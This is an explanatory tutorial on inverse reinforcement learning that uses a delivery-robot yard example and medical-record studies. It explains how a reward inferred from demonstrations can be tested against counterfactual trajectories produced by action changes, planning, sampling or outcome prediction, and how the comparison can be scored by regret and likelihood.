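# Testing inferred goals against the trajectories a demonstrator did not take

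## What the test is and the background it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a demonstrator's goals from a record of its actions. The demonstrator may be a person, a robot or a computer model. A learner, usually a program, uses the record to infer a reward function, which gives each step a number. It assumes that the demonstrator seeks a high total. The method suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. For example, Abbeel and Ng wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well.

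Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a package across a yard. Mud lies on the direct path to the door, and the robot goes round it, which adds two steps. The learner infers that mud carries a large penalty. That goal fits what the robot did, but it also has implications for what the robot did not do, and for yards where nobody has observed it yet. If the penalty is large, the robot should accept a detour much longer than two steps, and any other dry path of the same length should have been just as good. To test the goal, the learner works out which other trajectories the inferred reward would have permitted or even favoured, and checks whether that reward explains why the demonstrator took none of them.

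Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this robot to study the reverse situation, in which the robot picks demonstrations to show a person and the person has to guess the reward. They start from the premise that a demonstration reveals a goal only by contrast with an alternative. A robot that walks six steps to a door shows very little by itself, but if it could have walked four steps through mud, the longer walk shows that it avoids mud. The path through the mud is a counterfactual trajectory, one that the observer thinks the demonstrator could have taken but did not. An observer who has a different counterfactual in mind will draw a different lesson from the same walk.

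### The terms

The usual description of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Following Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and with slightly simpler symbols, it is a list of seven things:

$$M = (S, A, T, I, \gamma, H, r)$$

$S$ is the set of states, here the places where the robot can stand. $A$ is the set of actions, here its moves. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $I$ gives the probability of each starting state. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps before the task ends. The discount factor $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The reward function $r$ assigns a numerical reward to each step. An MDP is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

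A trajectory is one run through that map, a sequence of states and actions from a start to an end:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k)$$

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The probability of a trajectory is therefore the product of the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions, given by $\pi$, and of the resulting state changes, given by $T$. In the yard every move succeeds, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a path. If the robot sometimes slipped, a good choice could lead to a poor trajectory, and a fair test would have to compare the average results of policies.

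Most work on the subject writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a step, such as whether it crosses mud. With $\phi(s,a)$ for the features of a step and $w$ for their weights,

$$r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a), \qquad R(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau)$$

where $f(\tau)$ adds up the features along the whole trajectory (with no discounting). To score a path, one counts what it contains and multiplies each count by its weight. Lee and colleagues' full version of the delivery task has three features: mud with a weight of −3, a battery recharge with 3.5, and each action taken with −1. Real applications need more. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers by 22 counts, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. Somebody has to draw up the list of features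 beforehand, and a property that is missing from it can receive no weight, however much the demonstrator cares about it.

An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected total:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for this policy. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. It starts with the MDP stripped of its reward, together with a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrated trajectories, and looks for an inferred reward $\hat r$:

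$$(M \setminus r,\; \mathcal{D}) \;\longrightarrow\; \hat r$$

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's policy directly without inferring its purpose. It defines inverse reinforcement learning as finding the weights that best explain the observed behaviour, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses nearly the same words. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what it means for weights to "explain" behaviour.

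To get from behaviour to reward the learner also needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. The strict model is that it always chooses optimally. Few people do, and a single lapse can leave the strict model with no sensible reward that fits. The common alternative is the Boltzmann model, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, apply to a person choosing from a stated set of options. For trajectories it reads

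$$P(\tau \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta R(\tau)\big)}{\sum_{\tau' \in C} \exp\big(\beta R(\tau')\big)}$$

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant $\beta$, so better trajectories are likelier and worse ones remain possible. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes optimal, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) sets out. (Some authors divide by $\beta$, in which case a large value means more noise.)

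*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form. Suppose all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best reward by a certain average amount. Many probability distributions fit that description. The one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann distribution, and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of $\beta$. The formula is therefore a cautious default rather than a discovery about people, and *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* counts the gap between the model and real human behaviour as a bottleneck for robots that work alongside people.

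The $C$ in the formula is the choice set, the trajectories among which the demonstrator was choosing. It appears in the denominator, so the probability of each trajectory depends on which others are in the set. *LESS is More* (2020) illustrates this with a choice of routes. With one route to the left and an equally good one to the right, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right, much like the first and just as good, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although neither the person nor the left-hand route has changed.

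The probabilities also depend on whether the formula applies to whole trajectories or to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two on three equally good paths, two of which share their first steps and divide later. The model gives each path a probability of one third when applied to trajectories, but when applied to actions it gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each. Two learners with the same data and map can therefore assign different probabilities to the same choice.

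### Why fitting the demonstrations is not enough

Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that the problem in its plain form has an absurd solution, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. In the yard, this reward fits the robot's detour perfectly, but it would fit the direct path or driving in circles equally well. The learner has to find a reward that distinguishes desired policies from undesired ones, as The Gradient's plain-language account, *Learning from humans*, explains.

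The difficulty persists in newer methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from suboptimal demonstrators, encounters a variant of the zero reward that assigns the same small value to every action in every state. When all trajectories have the same length, this reward scores them equally. It satisfies every condition that the demonstrations impose, so a solver may return it, depending on how the solver breaks ties.

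A learner can simply rule out the zero reward, as Lee and colleagues do by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1. This also fixes the scale, which is otherwise arbitrary for an optimal demonstrator, because a step penalty of 1 with a mud penalty of 3 is the same goal as 10 with 30. Other remedies are more instructive because they use behaviour that the demonstrator did not show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* picks, from the rewards that fit, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm generates the policies it compares with the expert. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and looks for new weights under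 which the expert beats every policy on the list. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a negligible lead.

That procedure already resembles the test, but Abbeel and Ng designed it for imitation. It guarantees only that the resulting policy does about as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the reward itself. This does not matter for a learner that only has to cross the same yard, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know the robot's goal.

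A zero reward is easy to recognise, but a sensible-looking reward with the wrong numbers is harder to spot. The robot's two-step detour shows only that a patch of mud is at least as bad as two extra steps, and many penalties for mud satisfy that. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour under a stated model of choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that its members can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. More data of the same kind may not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Some of the differences between these rewards are harmless because they never change the best policy. Gleave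 and Toyer observe that others do change it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Checking the reward against the demonstrations alone will not reveal such differences.

### What a comparison can show

The test uses the inferred reward to score both a demonstrated trajectory $\tau_D$ and a counterfactual trajectory $\tau'$, which the demonstrator did not take. Suppose a learner inferred that the robot cares only about the number of steps. Under that reward, the direct path scores higher than the detour the robot took. Such a mismatch, $\hat R(\tau') > \hat R(\tau_D)$, can be interpreted in three ways.

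The reward may be wrong, which is the problem the test is meant to find. In the example, it is wrong because the learner gave mud no weight. A reward can also be wrong because the list of features leaves out something that matters.

The demonstrator may also have passed over an option because it was not available. There may be a locked gate on the direct path, or a rule against driving over the lawn, or the path may be missing from the robot's map. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping while a cheaper packet with more peanuts lies on the same shelf. The shopper never noticed the cheaper packet, so it was not in the choice set even though it was within reach. An observer who assumes that the shopper weighed both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

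A mismatch may also mean that the demonstrator erred. Abbeel and Ng assume an expert who is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to earn a high total reward, and this allowance is necessary. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to taxi data and then predicted the routes of trips they had held back. The model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of those trips. On the rest, the driver spent more than a tenth of the journey off the predicted route. Some of that is surely error, and some must come from traffic, closed roads and preferences that the model's 22 counts don't cover, but the match rates are not enough to separate these causes. A learner that rejected a reward at the first mismatch would have rejected the best model in that study.

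The two totals are the same under all three readings, so comparing them is not enough to tell which reading is correct. If the learner rejects the reward when the gate was locked, the result is a false alarm, because the reward was right. The opposite failure is a missed error, where a wrong reward passes the test. Treating every mismatch as a slip by the demonstrator reliably produces missed errors.

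If $\hat R(\tau') = \hat R(\tau_D)$, the inferred reward is consistent with the demonstrator's choice but doesn't explain it, because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with that reward would take the two trajectories equally often. The zero reward fails only in this way, since it scores all trajectories equally. Not every tie counts against a reward, though. If two dry detours of equal length run to the left and right of the mud, a robot that goes left may have done so only because it had to pick a side. If it goes left on all of fifty deliveries, that suggests the inferred reward is missing a feature.

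When the taken trajectory scores higher than an alternative under the inferred reward, that reward explains why the demonstrator did not choose the alternative. How strongly this supports the reward depends on the alternative. Almost any reward that penalizes steps will explain why the robot did not circle the yard twice before delivering the package.

### Two yards

In a small example of the test, a robot has to cross two yards, each with a direct path through one patch of mud and a dry detour.

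| Yard | Path | Steps | Mud patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct | 4 | 1 |
| A | Detour | 6 | 0 |
| B | Direct | 4 | 1 |
| B | Detour | 8 | 0 |

Each step costs the robot 1 and each mud patch costs it 3, the same ratio that Lee and colleagues gave theirs. The learner does not know this. It has watched the robot take the detour in yard A and has not seen it in yard B. The rival hypothesis, "mud is very costly", keeps the step cost at 1 and puts the mud cost at 10:

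$$R_3(\tau) = -(\text{steps}) - 3 \times (\text{mud patches})$$

$$R_{10}(\tau) = -(\text{steps}) - 10 \times (\text{mud patches})$$

The test uses a second yard because one environment tends to leave the reward ambiguous. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity, provided the demonstrator acts with some randomness, as if it earned a bonus for varying its actions. Whether two yards are different enough depends on which hypotheses the learner wants to distinguish. In Lee and colleagues' paper, the second yard has two patches of mud and a detour of four extra steps around them. Yard B keeps the four extra steps but has only one patch, so it differs from yard A only in the length of the detour. Any disagreement between the two hypotheses in yard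 B must therefore come from how many steps a patch of mud is worth.

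## Generating the trajectories the demonstrator did not take

Each example yard has two paths, so it is obvious what to compare, but a real yard has far more. A robot that can move in four directions has 4,096 possible sequences of six moves and about a trillion of twenty, nearly all of them pointless. As Ziebart and colleagues note, the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon, which rules out listing them all. The learner needs a procedure that picks a manageable number of counterfactual trajectories. The choice of procedure matters because the test can catch an error in the reward only if one of those trajectories exposes it.

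### Changing one action

The oldest procedure changes a single action in the demonstrated trajectory, then follows the demonstrator's own policy from the resulting state. It goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

Let $\mu_\pi^{(s,a)}$ stand for the feature counts that the demonstrator can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. If the demonstrator chose optimally, the action it took must have been at least as good as any other action $b$:

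$$w \cdot \left(\mu_\pi^{(s,a)} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\right) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } (s,a) \text{ in the demonstration and every } b \in A$$

Each inequality restricts the possible weights to one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every inequality are those that the comparisons cannot rule out.

Suppose that in yard A one changed action puts the robot into the mud, and its policy then carries it straight on to the door. The result is the direct path. The detour has 6 steps and no mud, the direct path has 4 steps and one patch, and the difference gives

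$$2\,w_{\text{step}} - w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0$$

With a step weight of −1, the mud weight must be −2 or lower, so −3 and −10 both pass. Another changed action sends the robot one step back, after which it returns and carries on. This adds only two steps, so $-2\,w_{\text{step}} \ge 0$, which means the robot's goal cannot reward extra steps.

The procedure takes little compute. The delivery robot has six actions (four moves, picking up and dropping), so a six-step path has only 30 one-action changes. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered changing several actions at once. The number of trajectories then grows roughly as the path length times $|A|^n$ for $n$ changes, which is 1,296 for three changes to this path. Many of the extra trajectories give only looser versions of inequalities the learner already has.

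But a single change may not take the robot far enough from its route. Suppose the mud lies two steps off the route and the robot's policy turns back after one step towards it. Then none of the changed trajectories crosses the mud, so none yields an inequality about it. The learner must also know what the demonstrator would do after a wrong turn, which a recording of one good trajectory does not show.

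Lee and colleagues raise a different objection, that a one-action change may produce a trajectory that fits no reward at all. For example, the robot might drive through the same patch of mud on the way out and on the way back. If one changed action sends it round the mud on the way out, it then follows its own policy again and drives through the mud on the way back. No reward in the delivery task favours this trajectory, because if the detour is worth taking on the way out, it is also worth taking on the way back. The trajectory would fit a reward only if the mud and the detour were exactly tied, or if the reward included a feature that differs between the two legs, such as carrying the package, which is not on Lee and colleagues' list.

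The odd trajectory still gives a valid inequality, since the robot could have driven it and did not, but it doesn't represent a rival goal. The obvious rival is a robot that dislikes mud more and goes around it both ways, and producing that trajectory requires changing more than one action. Lee and colleagues care about this because they model human observers, who are unlikely to work through a path step by step. In their user study, choosing demonstrations with people's likely counterfactuals in mind helped on difficult prediction tests but hurt on easy ones.

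### Planning under the inferred reward

A learner can also ask which trajectory the inferred reward favours most. A planner computes that trajectory, and if it scores higher than the demonstration, the learner has found a mismatch and can revise the reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats this cycle. With $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature counts and $\mu^{(j)}$ for those of the policies already on the list, each round solves

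$$\max_{t,\; \|w\|_2 \le 1} t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu_E \ge w \cdot \mu^{(j)} + t \;\text{ for all } j$$

and then plans under the resulting $w$. In yard A, with no discounting and a limit of 20 steps, the cycle runs as follows if the list starts with the direct path.

| Round | Path just added to the list | Weights that best separate the detour from the list (step, mud) | Best path under those weights |
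|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct: 4 steps, 1 mud patch | 0.89, −0.45 | Wander on dry ground for all 20 steps |
| 2 | Wandering: 20 steps, no mud | −0.06, −1.00 | The detour |

The first guess is that the robot's goal is to take steps, since the detour has more of them. Planning for that goal shows the guess is wrong, because a robot with that goal would have taken even more steps. The second reward makes the detour optimal, so planning then produces the detour itself. The algorithm stops because no weights can score the detour higher than an identical trajectory.

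It stops with a penalty of 16 steps for a mud patch, when the true penalty is 3. The 16 is itself an artifact of the time limit, since the same calculation gives 6 when the limit is 10 steps. A robot following the inferred reward would take the eight-step detour in yard B, whereas the real robot would drive through the mud. Planning removed the gross error but did not correct the size of the penalty, because every mud penalty above 2 leads to the same best path in yard A.

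Each round requires the solution of a whole planning problem, but Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds stays manageable. Their bound grows with the number of features $k$, the required precision $\epsilon$ and the discount factor, and not with the number of states:

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

A planner also has little to offer once the reward looks right. If the inferred reward already favours the demonstrated trajectory, the planner simply returns that trajectory, and the learner has nothing to compare it with. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, avoid this by paying the planner a bonus for differing from the demonstration. Their method looks for weights that satisfy

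$$w \cdot f(\tau_D) + \zeta \;\ge\; \max_{\tau}\,\big[\, w \cdot f(\tau) + L(\tau) \,\big]$$

Here $L(\tau)$ is the bonus, for example one point for every place that $\tau$ visits and the demonstrator did not. The slack $\zeta$ lets the demonstration fall short, at a penalty. The method plans under the reward plus the bonus, compares the feature counts of the planned and demonstrated trajectories, shifts the weights towards the demonstration, and repeats. The planning step can use any fast planner. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to plan paths for outdoor robots.

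In yard A, the true reward $R_3$ gives the detour −6 and the direct path −7. If the direct path crosses three squares that the detour avoids, the bonus raises its total to −4 and the planner returns it. This gives the learner the most relevant alternative in the yard, which planning under $R_3$ alone would never have produced. The learner then has to remove the bonus before comparing totals in the test. Otherwise it would reject the correct reward, because the detour scores only one point higher than the direct path without the bonus.

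When the method learns weights, it keeps the bonus on and requires the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin. Ziebart and colleagues object that often no reward can make imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. On their held-out taxi trips, the maximum-margin model matched at least 90% of the route on 47% of trips, compared with 53% for their own model. This modest difference supports the objection, but it reflects how well the models predict routes rather than whether they find the right goal.

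### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another procedure, based on Ziebart and colleagues' model, draws trajectories at random with their Boltzmann probabilities, so that good ones come up often and terrible ones almost never. If two dry detours tie, a planner returns whichever its tie-breaking rule prefers, while a sampler returns both about equally often. The learner can then see how much freedom the inferred reward leaves the demonstrator.

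Drawing such samples does not require a list of all paths. The learner works backwards from the end of the task and computes for each state a number $Z_s$, which adds up the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow:

$$Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = \frac{Z_{s,a}}{Z_s}$$

The sampler then draws actions one at a time from $P(a \mid s)$, starting at the beginning of the trajectory. For the Pittsburgh road network, which has over 300,000 segments, Ziebart and colleagues simplified further by considering only a fixed class of reasonably good paths. This saved time and excluded routes that go round in circles, but it also meant that the modellers partly decided which routes counted as alternatives before using the data.

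When actions have random results, the formula is only an approximation, which Ziebart and colleagues derive by assuming that this randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. The approximation can fail badly. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −1, while a gamble gives 0 half the time and −10 the other half. The gamble's average reward is −5, which is much worse. But the formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives about 0.50 for the gamble and 0.37 for the safe action, so the sampler takes the gamble more often. A learner that generates alternatives this way will treat reckless options as likely choices for the demonstrator, even though a sensible agent with the same reward would avoid them. The maximum causal entropy model, the subject of Gleave and Toyer's primer, is an alternative for such cases.

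Robot arms pose a further difficulty, because their positions and forces vary continuously and nobody may have an accurate model of how they move. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the sum over trajectories from a limited number of runs. If the runs come from a sampling distribution $q$, the estimate is

$$\hat Z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp\big(\hat R(\tau_j)\big)}{q(\tau_j)}$$

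Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for the sampler visiting some trajectories more often than others. Earlier methods sampled uniformly or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning instead alternates between moving the sampler towards trajectories with high reward under the current estimate and updating that estimate with the new runs.

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) points out that once the reward is right, the ideal sampling distribution is the distribution of the demonstrations. Any systematic difference between the samples and the demonstrations is therefore a sign that the reward or the sampler is still wrong.

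Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real two-armed robot. The robot learned to place a dish in a rack after 90 sampled runs and succeeded every time, while an earlier method that did not adapt its sampling never succeeded. On a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, a policy learned together with the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time with the cup in new positions. When the researchers kept the learned reward and optimised a new policy from it, success fell to 34%. Finn and colleagues explain that such rewards tend to account for the demonstrations only locally. The samples had covered the region around the policy being trained, so nothing had corrected the reward outside that region.

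Sampling can also miss the most important path, even in a small yard. With $\beta = 1$ and only the two paths of yard A, $R_3$ produces the direct path in about 27% of samples, and $R_{10}$ produces it about once in 3,000. A learner that believes $R_{10}$ and draws a few hundred samples will probably never sample the path across the mud. If the samples are runs of a physical machine, bad trajectories can also damage things. A reward that Finn and colleagues wrote by hand for the dish task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

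### Planning under other goals that fit

Planning and sampling both rely on a single inferred reward. Lee and colleagues instead start from a belief, a probability distribution over all the rewards that the demonstrator might have. They draw a reward $w'$ from the belief, compute the best policy $\pi_{w'}$ for it, and compare the result with the demonstration over the whole task, starting from the first state $s_0$:

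$$w \cdot \left(\mu_\pi^{s_0} - \mu_{\pi_{w'}}^{s_0}\right) \ge 0$$

Here $w$ is the demonstrator's real weights, which the inequality constrains. The inequality has the same form as the one for a single changed action, but the alternative now follows a coherent goal from start to finish. For example, a robot whose sampled weights heavily penalize mud avoids it on the way out and on the way back.

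Before any demonstration, Lee and colleagues treat every direction of the weight vector as equally likely. With two features, steps and mud, the possible rewards form a circle. The detour in yard A narrows them to an arc of about 27 degrees, in which steps are penalized and a mud patch is penalized at least as much as two steps. If the learner draws rewards evenly from this arc and plans under each in yard B, about 47% of the plans drive through the mud and 53% take the eight-step detour, so the evidence still permits goals that lead to either path. If the real robot then drives through, comparing its path with the detour gives $w_{\text{mud}} \ge 4\,w_{\text{step}}$, so a mud patch is penalized at most as much as four steps. The detour in yard A could not provide this upper limit.

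In yard A itself, the same procedure only repeats the demonstration, apart from ties at the edge of the arc, because every reward left in the arc makes the detour optimal. To get an alternative, the learner has to plan in a different yard or go back to the belief it held before the demonstration.

The percentages also depend on the learner's starting belief. A belief spread evenly over directions is not spread evenly over penalties for mud, and a different starting belief would give different percentages. Lee and colleagues draw new rewards after each demonstration, and note that an earlier method, which drew its candidates once at the start, was sensitive to that first draw. But redrawing cannot produce a goal that the features are unable to express.

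### When there are only records

In the cases so far, the learner could work out or test what a different action would have led to. It usually can't do this in medicine, because hospital records contain only the outcomes of the treatments doctors chose, and nobody can go back and withhold an antibiotic that a patient received.

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, estimate the missing outcomes from the records. For a patient with history $h_t$, meaning all measurements and treatments so far, they define the features of an action as its predicted result:

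$$r(h_t, a_t) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{t+1}[a_t] \mid h_t\,\big]$$

$Y_{t+1}[a_t]$ is the patient's condition at the next time step under action $a_t$, whether or not the doctor took it. The weights represent how much the doctor cares about, for example, shrinking a tumour compared with avoiding side effects. To build a longer alternative trajectory, the method adds the chosen action and its predicted outcome to the history, predicts again, and repeats. Any error in one prediction therefore becomes part of the history used for the next.

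The prediction is tricky because doctors don't treat at random. They tend to give antibiotics to patients who are getting worse, so the records link antibiotics with bad outcomes, and a naive model would predict that the drug does harm. Bica and colleagues use a model that corrects for this under three assumptions: the recorded outcome is what the recorded treatment would produce (consistency), every action has some chance of occurring at every step (overlap), and the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome (no hidden confounders). Nobody can fully check the last assumption from the records. If a doctor acted on a patient's pallor and never wrote it down, the estimated alternatives will be inaccurate, and the inferred goal may be too.

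The researchers first tested their method on 10,000 simulated patient trajectories, where they knew the doctor's weights were −0.3 for tumour volume and −0.7 for side effects. Over ten runs, their method recovered these weights best. A second method, which used an ordinary predictor with the full patient history, found the right trade-off, but its weights varied much more from run to run. A third, which used only the patient's current condition, failed to recover the weights. Treatments in this simulation affect the patient for five time steps, so the current condition alone was not enough to predict their consequences.

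They then applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Lowering the patient's temperature got the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, which agrees with medical guidelines. The inferred policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' actions, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative method. Because the doctors' true weights are unknown, these results show that the inferred weights are plausible and predict well, but only the simulation shows that the method can find the right goal.

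The simplest picture of a demonstrator, an expert who always takes the best action, conflicts with overlap because the records then contain no other actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, work out what a learner can still know in that case. They consider every model of the world that agrees with the records, and sort rewards by whether they make the expert optimal under all of these models, only some, or none. The records confirm the rewards in the first group and rule out those in the last. More data of the same kind cannot settle the rest.

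The records can confirm only a narrow group of rewards. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the records contain only an expert who never varies its choice, every confirmed reward must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Suppose a robot leaves a smooth path for rough gravel because the smooth path ends at a wall. Its true reward makes gravel worse than smooth ground, but the robot accepts gravel now to reach its destination later. The learner has never seen anyone take the smooth path, so it cannot rule out that the path leads to the same place as the gravel. If it did, a robot with the true reward would have taken the smooth path. The learner therefore cannot confirm the true reward, and any reward it can confirm gives the gravel at least as much immediate reward as the smooth path. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this brings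 inverse reinforcement learning close to copying behaviour.

The remedy is a second set of records from someone who explores more. If the learner knows that the untaken action leads somewhere different, and knows where, then some confirmed rewards give it a higher value than the expert's action. Bica and colleagues can infer more without such records because their model generalises from similar patients, some of whom did receive the other treatment. Lazzati and colleagues treat each state separately, so they don't use evidence from similar cases. They disagree about how far to trust resemblance between cases, which the records alone cannot settle.

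### Alternatives that were never possible

The accuracy of a counterfactual trajectory depends on the model of the world that produced it. Suppose the robot's only goal is to minimize the number of steps, but its wheels sink in mud, so it needs three extra steps to get out of each patch. The direct path then takes seven steps in both yards, so the robot takes the six-step detour in yard A but would drive through the mud in yard B, where the detour takes eight.

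If the learner's model leaves out the robot sinking in mud, it will list a four-step direct path in yard A that the demonstrator could not have taken. The correct reward, −1 per step and nothing else, gives this path −4 and the detour −6, so the test wrongly rejects that reward. The learner may then add a mud penalty of 3, which makes the right prediction in both yards. The error would show only if someone fitted the robot with wider wheels. The robot would then start driving through mud, but the learner would still expect it to go round whenever the detour was short.

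Planning is especially exposed to such errors because a planner searches all trajectories for the highest total, and is likely to find and exploit any place where the model overestimates it. Changing one action exposes the learner less, because much of the resulting trajectory may pass through states the demonstrator visited. Finn and colleagues avoid the problem by running every sampled trajectory on the robot itself.

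Lazzati and colleagues' second algorithm is cautious about an uncertain model. It gives the expert's action the lowest value that any plausible model allows and gives each alternative the highest. If the expert's action still has the highest value everywhere along the expert's route, the reward passes under every plausible model. This caution requires more data and leaves more rewards undecided, and it protects the learner only if the true model is among those the learner considers plausible.

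### The methods side by side

| Method | Cost | What the learner must know | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one action, then follow the demonstrator's policy | Low: path length times the number of other actions | The world model, and the demonstrator's policy off the recorded path | Alternatives that need several changes; some trajectories fit no goal |
| Plan the best trajectory under the inferred reward | One full planning problem per round | The world model or a simulator, and the features | Returns the demonstration once the reward fits it, even if the weights are wrong |
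| Plan with a bonus for being different | One full planning problem per round | As above, and a measure of difference | Depends on the size of the bonus; as a way to learn weights, it suits imperfect demonstrators poorly |
| Sample in proportion to exponentiated reward | One backward pass on a small map; many runs on a physical robot | The world model or the ability to run trials | Rarely produces what the inferred reward rates as bad; may favour gambles when outcomes are random |
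| Draw a reward from the belief and plan under it | One planning problem per sampled reward | The world model, the features and a starting belief | Goals outside the belief or the feature list; repeats the demonstration in a yard already seen |
| Estimate outcomes from records | Fitting a prediction model to a large set of records | Records that include the other actions and everything that influenced the choice | Hidden causes, and actions that nobody recorded |

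## Scoring the comparison and deciding whether the goal explains the behaviour

The learner now has a list of alternatives and must decide whether the inferred reward explains why the demonstrator took none of them. It can use several scores, which can disagree about the same reward. If the learner has seen only the detour in yard A, none of these scores favours the true mud cost of 3 over the false cost of 10.

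### Regret and likelihood

Regret is the reward that the demonstrator lost by taking its own trajectory instead of the best one in the choice set, as measured by the inferred reward:

$$\text{regret}(\tau_D) = \max_{\tau \in C} \hat R(\tau) - \hat R(\tau_D)$$

This score suits a demonstrator that rarely errs. It is easy to interpret: in the yards, a regret of 2 is worth two steps. But it does not measure how much better the demonstrated trajectory is than the alternatives. In yard A the detour is the best path under both $R_3$ and $R_{10}$, so the regret is zero for both, as it is for the zero reward. Regret also depends on the scale of the weights, so a learner that compares rewards must fix the scale first.

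The likelihood is the probability that the Boltzmann model gives to what the demonstrator did. It suits a demonstrator that makes mistakes, and it separates narrow wins from clear ones. For a mud cost $c$ and $\beta = 1$, the detour in yard A beats the direct path by $c - 2$, and the direct path in yard B beats the detour by $4 - c$. The probabilities are therefore

$$P_A(\text{detour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-2)}}, \qquad P_B(\text{direct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4-c)}}$$

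Suppose the learner now watches the robot cross yard B, and the robot drives through the mud.

| Observed choice | Regret, mud cost 3 | Regret, mud cost 10 | Probability, mud cost 3 | Probability, mud cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard A: detour | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.9997 |
| Yard B: direct | 0 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.0025 |
| Both | 0 | 6 | 0.534 | 0.0025 |

After yard A the wrong reward fits better, and a mud cost above 10 would fit better still. The probability of the detour keeps rising with the mud cost, so a learner that maximised the likelihood of this one crossing would choose the largest cost it was allowed to consider. Yard B reverses the ranking. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes how a Bayesian learner multiplies the likelihood of each reward by its prior probability and can compare any two rewards by the ratio of these products. If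 the learner starts with even odds, yard A moves them to 1.4 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward, and yard B then moves them to about 216 to 1 in favour of the right one.

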